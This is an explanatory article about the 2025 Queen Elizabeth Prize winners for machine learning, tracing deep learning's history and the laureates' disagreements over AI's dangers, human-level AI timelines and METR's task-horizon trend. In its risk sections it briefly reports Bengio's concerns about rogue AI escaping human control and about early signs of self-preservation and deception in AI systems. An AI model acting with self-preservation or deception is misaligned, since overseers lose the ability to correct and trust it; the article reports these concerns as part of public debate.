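# The 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize laureates' public disagreement over AI risk

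## What was the prize for, and how do its winners tell the history of deep learning?

The Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering (QEPrize) is a £500,000 international award, run by a British charitable foundation, for engineering that has benefited humanity. In February 2025 the foundation named seven winners for their work on modern machine learning, the technology behind today's artificial intelligence: Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, John Hopfield and Yoshua Bengio, along with Fei-Fei Li, Bill Dally and Jensen Huang. King Charles III presented the prize at St James's Palace in London on 5 November, according to Princeton University's *Nobel laureate John Hopfield and alumna Fei-Fei Li honored by King Charles* (2025). On 6 November all the laureates except Hopfield discussed their work with Madhumita Murgia, AI editor of the Financial Times, at the newspaper's Future of AI Summit in London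 (the FT conversation).

The winners share the credit for the technology but disagree about its future. One dispute is about human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly everything a person can do, though the laureates use the term in different senses. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A separate dispute is about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In the FT conversation, the laureates disagreed about human-level AI and barely discussed existential risk. The evidence that they disagree about AI's dangers comes mainly from interviews and their other public statements.

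### Algorithms, hardware and data

In the QEPrize citation, the judges attributed recent progress in AI to a combination of algorithms, processing power and datasets, and honoured people for each. They honoured Bengio, Hinton, Hopfield and LeCun for the algorithms. All four championed artificial neural networks long before these became the dominant approach. When LeCun looked for colleagues in the 1980s, the subject was "practically a dead field", according to a Financial Times profile quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*.

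Huang, the founder and chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and Dally, its chief scientist, won for hardware. Nvidia makes graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built them to draw images on screens. Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, won for data, in particular ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. She conceived and began building it while on the Princeton faculty. Princeton University's *John Hopfield and Fei-Fei Li win Queen Elizabeth Prize* (2025) also lists Jia Deng, Kai Li and Olga Russakovsky among the project's senior researchers.

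### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple computing units, loosely modelled on brain cells, with adjustable connections between them. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection that carried it, adds up the results and passes on a signal of its own. What a network has learned is stored in its weights, and a training procedure, not an engineer, sets them using examples. In his statement for the prize, published by the Royal Academy of Engineering, Hopfield described this borrowing from biology, with adjustable parameters in place of the brain's synapses and massive data sets in place of exploring the world.

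Hopfield's own contribution, from 1982, is a network that works as an associative memory, recalling a whole pattern from a damaged or partial one. *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (Nobel Committee for Physics, 2024) describes the mechanism. Every unit i is either on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = 0). At random moments a unit adds up the weighted signals from all the others, hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, and switches on if the sum is above zero and off otherwise. The weights reflect which units tend to be active together in the stored patterns. Because the connection from i to j is as strong as the one from j to i, each change of state lowers the energy E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed once over each pair, a quantity Hopfield borrowed from the physics of magnets. The network therefore keeps changing until its energy reaches a local minimum, and the stored patterns lie at these minima. Given a misspelled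 word, for example, it settles on the nearest word it has stored. Hinton, with Terrence Sejnowski and others, soon built a probabilistic version, the Boltzmann machine, which learns the statistics of a whole set of patterns and can generate new ones.

Most later networks arrange their units in layers. Data goes in at one end, passes through one or more "hidden" layers and comes out as an answer. Backpropagation is the standard way to train them. The algorithm compares the network's answer with the right one and expresses the mismatch as a single number, D. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating for every weight w how much D would change if that weight changed slightly (the derivative ∂D/∂w). Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces D, from w to w − η·∂D/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning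 boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that the network gradually becomes more accurate over thousands or even trillions of examples.

Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos published this scheme before Hinton, although popular accounts often credit him with inventing it. In 1986, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that it could train networks with a hidden layer to do things that networks without one cannot, such as recognising "one or the other but not both". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had pointed out such limitations in a 1969 book. The Nobel Committee noted that funding for neural networks dried up for a time after the book.

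A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. LLMs are the basis of today's chatbots, and of agents, which pursue a goal through a sequence of their own actions.

### Forty years short of data and chips

Murgia began the FT conversation by asking each laureate for a personal turning point. The Singju Post has put a transcript online, machine-made and not always right about who is speaking. Bengio went back to his days as a graduate student, when Hinton's early papers made him hope that a few simple principles, like the laws of physics, might explain intelligence. (He and Li each named a second moment too, about the technology's consequences: his came after ChatGPT appeared and hers in 2018.)

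Hinton chose an experiment from about 1984, in which he used backpropagation to train a very small network to predict the next word in a string of words. The network learned to turn each word into a set of features that captured something of its meaning, and the interactions between those features predicted the features of the next word. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) points out that if "Tuesday" and "Thursday" have nearly the same features, they will have nearly the same effects on the rest of the network, so what it learns about one word applies to the other.

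Hinton regards that model as a precursor of today's LLMs, with the same basic principles. Scaling it up took forty years, he said, because researchers lacked the computing power and the data, "and we didn't know that at the time," so they could not understand why their method was not solving everything. The method did work on small problems. By the mid-1990s, several American banks were reading the handwritten digits on checks with LeCun's convolutional networks, a layered design for images that builds on Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 work. But many researchers thought that training much deeper networks was out of reach.

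Around 2006 and 2007, Li was a new assistant professor working on computer vision, trying to get machines to recognise objects in everyday pictures. She had tried every algorithm she could find, including neural networks, but none generalised well enough to new examples. She and her student concluded that the algorithms needed more data, since a child takes in an enormous amount of visual experience in its first years and the machines had almost none. Over three years they assembled ImageNet, a dataset of 15 million images that people around the world sorted by hand into 22,000 categories.

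Dally tells the history through chips. In the late 1990s, at Stanford, he was working on the "memory wall", the problem that fetching a number from memory takes far more time and energy than doing arithmetic with it. He organised computations so that a chip did a lot of arithmetic for each memory access, an idea that led to general-purpose computing on GPUs. In 2010 he had breakfast with Andrew Ng, a Stanford colleague who was working at Google on a neural network that found cats in internet images. Dally recalled that it used 16,000 CPUs (ordinary processors). He and Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia repeated the experiment on 48 GPUs, in 2011 by Dally's recollection, and the result convinced Dally that Nvidia should build its chips for deep learning.

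The published record differs from this in its details. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) reported a three-day training run on 10 million images, using 16,000 processor cores spread over 1,000 machines. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), whose authors include Catanzaro and Ng, then reported training networks of the same size, a billion connections, on three GPU machines in a couple of days. The Register (2013) counted four GPUs in each server of the group's full cluster, so the three machines probably held twelve. It put the price of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000. Google could evidently afford to do without GPUs, at least for this experiment, but the university laboratories where most of the believers worked could not.

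The three pillars came together in 2012, in a yearly contest to sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories. Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's, entered a network trained on GPUs with more than a million of the labelled images, and it almost halved the previous error rate. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton described it as basically the kind of network LeCun had been developing for years, with a few novelties. All three pillars seem to have been necessary. Networks of this kind had existed since 1989 without mastering photographs, and researchers using other methods had access to ImageNet before 2012.

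The laureates weigh algorithms, data and hardware differently, and they tend to find the missing piece in their own field. Li thought it was data. Dally argued in a talk that the algorithms dated from the 1980s and large enough datasets from about 2005, which left fast hardware as "the missing ingredient" (Hart, 2018, *Bill Dally's talk transcript at ScaledML 2018, with video and slides*).

Huang went furthest, saying that after the discovery that deep learning worked, "the rest of it is really engineering extrapolation." He said researchers from Toronto, New York University and Stanford all approached Nvidia at around the same time, in about 2010. Their work reminded him of chip design, where he had been in the first generation of engineers to use high-level design tools. He saw that software might now scale as chips had, because an algorithm that runs in parallel on one GPU can run on several,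 and by the same logic on many systems or many data centres.

There is much truth in Huang's account. By Dally's 2018 figures, training Google's translation system took about fourteen times as much computation as training a leading image network. But the account leaves out some ideas that nobody could have extrapolated. One was the rectified linear unit, a change to the arithmetic inside each unit that made deep networks much easier to train. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton called it "an unexpected and pleasant surprise". Another was the transformer, the design behind LLMs, in which each part of the network selects which other parts to draw information from. Researchers also changed their minds about what networks should learn from, a question two of the laureates had been arguing about since the 1980s.

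### LeCun, Hinton and the argument over labels

In supervised learning, a person supplies the right answer for every training example, such as whether a picture shows a cat or a bus. In unsupervised learning, the system has to find structure in the data without these labels. LeCun recalled in London that, as a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton in the late 1980s, he considered supervised learning the only approach anyone had properly formulated. Hinton told him that only unsupervised learning would bring progress, but LeCun dismissed the idea.

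By the mid-2000s he had changed his mind, and he and Bengio were also pursuing unsupervised learning. Labels were scarce and expensive, and they carry little information. A label that picks one category out of 22,000 carries at most about 14 bits (log₂ 22,000), far less than the picture contains. Hinton and others found a way to learn from unlabelled pictures. They trained a first layer of units to capture enough of an image to reconstruct it, then a second layer to reconstruct the activity of the first, and so on upwards. Finally, they used the few labels they had to adjust the whole stack by backpropagation. Google's cat experiment was part of the same line of work, since its network learned to detect faces from unlabelled images.

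Then ImageNet arrived, with millions of labels. Supervised training worked so much better than the pioneers had expected that they "temporarily abandoned the whole program" of learning without labels, as one speaker in the FT conversation put it, jokingly blaming Li. The transcript attributes this remark to Murgia, but it is almost certainly LeCun's. The speaker uses "we" for the researchers who dropped the work, and the chapter times in *The Minds of Modern AI*, Video Highlight's summary of the video, place the passage in LeCun's part of the discussion. Someone on the panel then said that Bengio had stuck with the idea and "I didn't", but it is unclear who.

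LeCun said that only in about 2016 or 2017 did he and others begin telling fellow researchers that supervised learning would not achieve the field's goals. They proposed self-supervised learning, which hides part of the data, has the network predict it, and checks the prediction against the original. LLMs are the most successful example. They learn to predict the next word, which the text itself supplies, so any text can be used for training without anyone having to label it.

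Hinton was right that the largest gains would come from unlabeled data. But predicting the next word also gives the network a definite target and a measurable error at every step, which is much of what LeCun had liked about supervised learning. Hinton had set his tiny network the same task in 1984, before he and LeCun met.

The method suits text unusually well because the next word must come from a finite list. A video can continue in countless plausible ways, and in 2021 Bengio, LeCun and Hinton called representing them all "essentially an unsolved problem". LeCun told the London audience that he was now working on it with video and sensor data, and expected it to occupy the next few years.

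## What did the laureates say about AI's dangers when they met in London?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. In 2022, LeCun and Hinton both defended deep learning in interviews with VentureBeat against critics who said it had "hit a wall". In 2023, the two argued publicly about whether it could lead to human extinction.

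### The split of 2023

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak openly about the dangers of advanced AI. *Will AI kill everyone?*, a survey of what the three men have said about it, quotes him agreeing that AI "could figure out how to kill humans" and doubting that anyone could solve the problem. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity* quotes a New York Times interview in which he said he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away but no longer did.

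Bengio followed later that month with a blog post on how "rogue" AIs might arise, meaning autonomous systems whose behavior could be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity, perhaps all of it. He also worried about what people might do with the technology, and *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* reports that this made him feel "lost" and unsure whether his career had been worthwhile. He later signed a one-sentence statement warning of extinction, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*.

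In June LeCun told the BBC that the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control was "preposterously ridiculous", as Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* reported. He called the fear of a takeover a projection of human nature onto machines. He said that an advanced system would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who realised a system was unsafe would not build it.

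LeCun accepted that AI would surpass human intelligence, though he thought it would take years if not decades. The three may have moved in the same direction on timing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that many leading researchers, "including us three", had revised their earlier estimates that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. If Bengio described LeCun's view correctly, LeCun had changed his mind about the date without becoming any more worried about the outcome.

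By the autumn they were replying to each other's posts. Hinton and Bengio joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Andrew Ng, whose cat-finding network had impressed Dally, accused big technology companies of lying about some of the risks to shut out competitors. LeCun thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong. He accused them of a superiority complex that made them think AI was safe for them to control but dangerous for the public to control.

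They still stayed on good terms. That autumn LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, and wrote that people "can disagree about important things but still be good friends". When Murgia asked him in the FT conversation whether he and Hinton were friends today, he said yes, and recalled a 1985 lunch where they could finish each other's sentences.

### February 2025: a race, and a house cat

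The foundation announced the prize at the Science Museum in London on 4 February 2025. The photograph in Professional Engineering's *Machine learning pioneers win 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering* shows three of the winners, LeCun, Dally and Bengio, but not Hinton. Reporters had plenty to ask about. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just alarmed the American industry with an AI that rivalled the best US systems, reportedly with a tenth of the computing power. A week later, governments were due to meet in Paris for an AI summit, where Bengio would present the first International AI Safety Report.

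Clarke (2025) interviewed Bengio and LeCun for Sky News in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*. Bengio complained that the effort was going into winning the race rather than making sure "we are not going to build something that blows up in our face". He said military and economic races unavoidably lead people to cut corners on ethics, responsibility and safety. Money made matters worse, because more powerful systems are worth far more and a company with something to sell does not want to talk about the risks.

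He had a similar message for the politicians on their way to Paris. In The Guardian's *AI ‘godfather’ predicts another revolution in the tech in next five years* (2025), he said he wanted them to understand "the magnitude of what we are doing", both the power researchers were creating and the risks that came with it.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that LLMs were not intelligent and that people had deluded themselves about them. He told Sky News that no machine came close to understanding the physical world as well as a house cat does, and told The Guardian that a system as smart as a cat or a rat "would be a victory". But he expected another AI revolution within three to five years, because home robots and fully self-driving cars would need systems that understood the real world.

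LeCun's argument answers Bengio only in part. If LLMs understand so little, they are unlikely to become dangerous superintelligences by themselves. But Bengio's complaint was about how companies and countries behave when they compete, and competition can encourage carelessness whatever kind of AI they are building. He also described current systems as already "becoming superhuman in some dimensions". The revolution LeCun predicted, if it came, would supply some of the abilities he said were missing.

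Bengio and LeCun also drew different lessons from DeepSeek. Bengio thought the panic over it was feeding a race in which nobody was overseeing the investment. LeCun found it reassuring because it suggested that no one would dominate AI for long. He argued that if the United States became secretive for political or commercial reasons, the innovation would happen somewhere else.

LeCun was responding to a worry about monopoly, while Bengio was worried about haste, and both could be right. When many competitors are close together, it is hard for any of them to take control of the technology, but also hard for any of them to slow down.

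Lord Vallance, who chaired the prize foundation and was the UK's science minister, took a position somewhere between theirs. He told Sky News that he was alert to the risks, and that bodies such as Britain's new AI Safety Institute existed to foresee and prevent harm from human-like AI. He agreed with LeCun about DeepSeek, saying that there would probably be many companies and that "single-point dominance" was unlikely. In Clarke's report, he did not explain how an institute in one country would restrain a race between several countries.

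### The King's letter

All seven winners were in the same room for the first time on 5 November 2025, according to *2025* (2025), QEPrize's review of its year. They began the day at 10 Downing Street with a roundtable, officially about how Britain could produce its next generation of engineers, with Vallance and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall. UKTN's *Jensen Huang and other AI leaders presented award by King Charles* says the discussion also covered advances in machine learning and wind energy, the fields of the 2025 and 2024 prizes, but neither account mentions AI's dangers.

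The King raised AI's dangers at the ceremony in St James's Palace. Huang told reporters that the King's first words to him were "I need to talk to you", according to The Independent's *King warns of AI risks as he hands out awards*. The King had apparently wanted this conversation since a state dinner Huang attended, presumably the one for President Trump at Windsor in September. He then handed Huang what Huang called a letter, a copy of the speech the King had given to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023.

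In that speech the King described the development of advanced AI as "no less important than the discovery of electricity", and called for urgency and unity in tackling its risks. BBC's *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers* points out that politics had changed a lot since then. The summit in Paris had replaced "Safety" in its name with "Action". Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had discouraged the word "safety" because "it makes us sound like we're afraid".

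Describing the exchange, Huang said the King "obviously cares very deeply about AI safety" and believed in the technology's power to transform Britain and the world, but wanted to remind people that it could be used for good and for evil. When a reporter asked whether the King used AI himself, Huang replied that he was going to read the letter thoroughly.

The worry that people could use AI for evil is somewhat different from the one that made Hinton leave Google. Hinton and Bengio fear such misuse too, but they also fear systems that pursue harmful goals without anyone intending it. The King seems to have had misuse in mind at the palace, where he told some of the winners that "there's a lot of bad actors around".

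Huang's support for AI safety is therefore compatible with his rejection of existential risk. According to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he told reporters in July 2026 that the claim that AI would end humanity was "complete nonsense" and that scaring workers and companies away from using AI was the greater danger.

The King tried again in September 2026. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* relayed a Politico report that he would gather about 30 AI figures, including Huang, at Dumfries House in Scotland, but would not offer his own views. Huang attended the meeting on 17 September. The King did offer his views there, according to Associated Press' *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026). He spoke of the "existential dangers" of AI in the wrong hands and asked for sufficient means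 of control "before it is all too late".

### Li and the two extremes

Li also spoke briefly with the King at the palace about making sure that AI does good and that people know its risks. Afterwards she called AI "a double-edged sword", like all powerful technologies. She cited its benefits for healthcare, education and manufacturing. Her list of risks included changes to people's jobs, deepfakes and AI's ability to make decisions, but not extinction.

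She used the same image in an interview with Mishal Husain during the trip, published as Bloomberg's *The Godmother of AI Didn’t Expect It to Be This Massive* (2025). Li said that people may deliberately misuse a tool, or it may have unintended consequences. When Husain pointed out that very few companies held the power over AI, Li agreed that the major ones had the greatest impact on society and said she would like to see the technology "much more democratized".

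The laureates seem to have come closest to disagreeing directly about danger that week in Fei-Fei Li's interview for the BBC's *AI 'godmother' Fei-Fei Li says she is 'proud to be different'*, published on the day of the ceremony. She thought disagreement among scientists was healthy, but said "both extreme rhetorics concern me" and wanted scientists to be more moderate and stick to facts and science when they talk to the public about AI.

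She did not say whose rhetoric she meant. The BBC article puts her remarks next to Hinton's warnings of an "extinction-level threat" and LeCun's view that apocalyptic warnings are overblown, so readers could easily assume the two men were the extremes she had in mind. Neither man was responding to her or to the other, and both positions were already well known. She was objecting to the way people talk about the danger. Appealing to facts can rule out some careless claims, but it cannot settle whether Hinton is right, because he was warning about machines more capable than any that existed at the time.

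### What the panel left out

Two of the laureates mentioned AI's dangers in the opening round of the FT conversation, when Murgia asked for their turning points. Bengio's came after ChatGPT was released, about two and a half years earlier. He remembered thinking, "Uh-oh, what are we doing?" He asked himself what would happen if people built machines that understood language and had their own goals, which nobody controlled, and what would happen if the machines were smarter than people or people abused the power the machines gave them. He decided to shift his research and his career completely, to do whatever he could about it.

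Those few sentences contained most of the case for taking existential risk seriously. Murgia called his two moments different and "very interesting", then asked Dally about building the infrastructure for AI.

Li's second moment came in 2018, a couple of years after the program AlphaGo beat human champions at the board game Go. She was chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, working with customers in fields from healthcare to agriculture. She realised that AI was a "civilizational technology" that would affect every person and kind of business, and she wondered what principles should guide it. She returned to Stanford and co-founded an institute for what she calls human-centred AI, which is meant to keep human values at the centre of the technology. At least as she told it in London, she was thinking about what people would use AI for, whereas Bengio had been alarmed by the goals that machines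 might acquire.

Murgia did not ask about extinction or loss of control, and the laureates had no exchange about either. FT Live, the newspaper's events arm, described the session as covering the "ethical, social, and economic implications" of AI, but after the opening round most of the discussion was about whether the AI boom was a bubble and when human-level AI would arrive. During a discussion of Nvidia and the demand for its chips, Murgia invited the panel to jump in, "especially if you disagree". Bengio took the opportunity to mention that he was bringing together international experts to track AI's progress, its risks and what people were doing about them. Murgia then asked about company valuations.

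The Decoder's report of the panel is similar. It covers the demand for GPUs, the limits of LLMs and the hype around AI, but doesn't mention extinction. The laureates' silence on the subject was probably due in part to lack of time, since there were six speakers and Murgia was already warning that little time remained when she asked about human-level AI. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they had come to agree about the danger or were avoiding it.

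The summit's audience did hear about loss of control that day, in a separate interview that Bengio gave to Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times. Bengio (2025) wrote on social media afterwards that they discussed early signs of self-preservation and deception in AI systems, and possible technical and political remedies. He was able to make his case at greater length than on the panel, but LeCun and Huang had no chance to answer it. Li was also interviewed separately at the summit.

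Bengio also proposed that governments require AI companies to carry liability insurance against catastrophes, much as nuclear operators do. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect developers' precautions and charge careless developers more. Insurance would work less well for extinction, which would leave no one to compensate, than for smaller accidents. *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says* (Hersey, 2025) reports that he also told a London audience that governments should make developers be more open about how they manage risk, and that public investment in research on AI's dangers was the "most important project for the future of humanity".

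## How close did they think human-level AI was, and how do their answers look now?

Murgia's last question to each laureate was how many years machines would take to match "a human or even a clever animal like an octopus". Those are very different targets, and most of the laureates chose their own.

### Six answers

The Singju Post's transcript puts LeCun's answer and the start of Li's under Bengio's name, and Bengio's answer under LeCun's. Two reports from the time identify the correct speakers. PYMNTS's *AI Execs Say Tech Already Surpasses Humans in Some Ways*, which relays the Financial Times' story, quotes LeCun as saying that human-level AI would not be an event. Morris (2025), in *Why Some AI Leaders Say Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, quotes the opening and closing remarks of the answer labelled as LeCun's and credits both to Bengio.

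LeCun expected AI capabilities to expand gradually in various fields, with no single moment when AI reached human level. He expected significant progress towards a new paradigm over the next five to ten years, but said human-level AI would "take longer than we think".

Li said that machine intelligence had already surpassed people in some respects, since few people can recognise 22,000 kinds of object (the number of categories in ImageNet) or translate a hundred languages. She said other parts of it would never resemble human intelligence, just as airplanes don't fly like birds, and she thought human intelligence would always have a critical place in society.

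Huang said "we're already there" but called the question academic. He cared that AI had enough general intelligence for people to build useful things with it.

Hinton narrowed the question to how long it would be before a machine would always win a debate with you. He thought this would come "fairly definitely within twenty years", and probably sooner.

Dally called the timing of human-level AI the wrong question. He said the aim was to augment people, not replace them, so machines should do what most people can't, such as solving mathematical olympiad problems, and leave creativity and empathy to humans. He was not sure AI would ever manage either.

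Bengio disagreed. He saw no conceptual reason why machines could not eventually do "pretty much everything we can do", although they lagged in robotics and spatial tasks. He pointed to a trend that, if it continued, would bring AI to roughly the level of an employee in about five years. But he said the trend covered only one category of engineering tasks, that the uncertainty was large, and that people should be "really agnostic" about the future.

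Only Huang said that human-level AI had arrived, and he used a low standard for it. Morris's headline attributed his view to "some AI leaders", and the article counted LeCun among those who thought the change had partly begun, without mentioning that he was waiting for a new paradigm. Murgia had encouraged this reading when she closed the session by describing a consensus that "in some ways we think that future is here today". The laureates broadly accepted that progress would be gradual, but they had not agreed on what it was progress towards.

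### Was AI a bubble?

Some of the same disagreement had come out earlier, when Murgia asked Huang whether the AI boom was a bubble. He contrasted it with the dot-com years, when most of the optical fibre the industry laid went unused. He said almost every GPU is in use today.

Huang said that the computation needed for each answer and the number of answers people ask for are both growing exponentially. Demand for chips is the product of the two, so if both doubled in a year, demand would quadruple. Traditional software needs little computation once someone has written it, whereas an AI has to work out each answer when a user asks. That is why he calls data centres "factories" and thinks the world needs hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of them.

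Dally added that making models more efficient increases demand. Newer versions of attention, the step in which a model chooses which earlier words to draw on, get the same or better results with far less computation, so uses that were too expensive become affordable. He guessed that AI had reached perhaps one percent of its eventual demand.

Both men work for the company that sells the chips. They also leave out price. A company can keep every GPU busy and still charge customers less than it spends producing the answers.

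LeCun agreed with them about most of the investment. He said many applications could still be built on LLMs, and that if everyone had a wearable assistant, running them would take enormous computing power. He saw a bubble in the idea that developing LLMs further would produce human-level intelligence. "We're missing something big still," he said, and more data and infrastructure would not supply it. On his view, a data centre that serves assistants can pay for itself even if LLMs never get much smarter, but investors who are counting on it to produce human-level AI may lose a lot of money.

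Bengio made a milder version of the point, saying there would be financial consequences if progress fell short of expectations. Li thought the market would sometimes adjust, but that there was plenty left to discover in a field less than seventy-five years old.

By June 2026 LeCun was also worried about the AI business. He said AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). By then he was competing with those labs for investors.

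### Why LeCun thinks LLMs are not enough

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has raised about $1 billion to pursue a different approach from LLMs. At Davos in January, he said LLMs succeed "because language is easy", Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. LeCun said they can pass the bar exam and write code, but nobody has a domestic robot or a "level-five" car, one that can drive itself anywhere without a human.

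LeCun thinks LLMs lack a world model, a learned model that predicts how the physical world will behave. A system with a good one could plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the one that brings it closest to its goal. Some systems learn from video by predicting every pixel of the next frame. LeCun wants to predict a more abstract description of the scene, one that keeps the objects and leaves out unpredictable detail. For example, a driver needs to know that the car ahead will brake but can ignore how the leaves beside the road will move.

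He also said in Paris in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) recounted in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. If so, training on more text will not close the gap.

Li's work on spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space, starts from a similar observation. She told the London audience that even the most powerful language-based models "fail at rudimentary spatial intelligence tests". But on the panel she presented spatial intelligence as a new frontier for the field and did not say LLMs were a dead end.

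Bengio had raised a difficulty for LeCun's view during the bubble discussion. He thought people should stop calling these systems language models, because they only start that way and developers then train them as agents. If such a system reaches human level, it will be hard to say whether LeCun was wrong. At Davos, LeCun said that "training LLMs" or "training on text only" would never be enough. The claim about text is fairly safe, since developers already train their models on much more than text. The claim about LLMs is bolder, but whether it holds depends on how much a model can change and still count as an LLM.

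He also said at Davos that he could not imagine building agents that couldn't predict the consequences of their actions. Since then, agents built on LLMs have become good at long software projects. Either they have learned to predict well enough what their actions will do inside a computer, or agents need less foresight than he thought. His argument is still much stronger for physical tasks such as cooking and driving than for programming.

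LeCun's alternative is still unproven. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that researchers in his circle had made theoretical progress but current models remained brittle.

### Bengio's five years

Bengio was the only laureate to base his answer on a measured trend. He said that AIs' ability "to plan over different horizons" had grown exponentially for six years. He did not name a source, but his description fits the time-horizon measure that the evaluation nonprofit METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

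A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

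p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, H was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This is a measure of difficulty. The agent itself is usually several times faster than the person.

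METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time at seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. Bengio's "last six years" suggests he had the seven-month figure in mind. With a doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon would double nine times in the 63 months from August 2025 to November 2030, five years after the panel. It would grow 512-fold to about 1,170 hours, which is nearly seven months of full-time work. Few employees go that long without checking in with anyone, so "the level that an employee has" is a fair description of that horizon.

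The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the doubling time is four months, the same calculation gives a task that would take one person about sixty years.

So far the measurements have outrun both versions. The table starts from GPT-5 and applies each doubling time.

| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 hours | 6.5 hours | about 12 hours |
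| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 8 hours | 22 hours | about a work week |

The February figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a forecaster who had guessed a month earlier that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks to the suite and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon's current doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would not have reached 40 hours until about January 2028.

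The exact lengths are less reliable than the trend, partly because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of a forty-hour week could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

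Multiplying the time horizon by a given amount is also easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth may therefore have been easy to achieve, but this can't explain the growth since GPT-5, which was all above 30 minutes.

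A bigger problem for Bengio's forecast is that an AI able to complete long tasks may still be unable to do a job. METR's tasks are less messy than real work because they are self-contained and a computer can check whether they succeeded. The people METR times also have little background knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. His comparison has weaknesses, since he inferred the METR figures from other benchmark scores and employees may give an AI some tasks that nobody could do, but these are unlikely to fully explain such a large gap. The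 trend Bengio cited is well ahead of schedule, but AI may be much further from the level of an employee than the trend implies.

He had also said that AI that does AI research could "change the game", though he made clear that he was not predicting it. A year later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for it inside one of the leading companies. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own work was probably responsible for most of the difference. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

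In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He thought the speed-up ruled out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel out the extra labour, though the shortage could still limit progress later.

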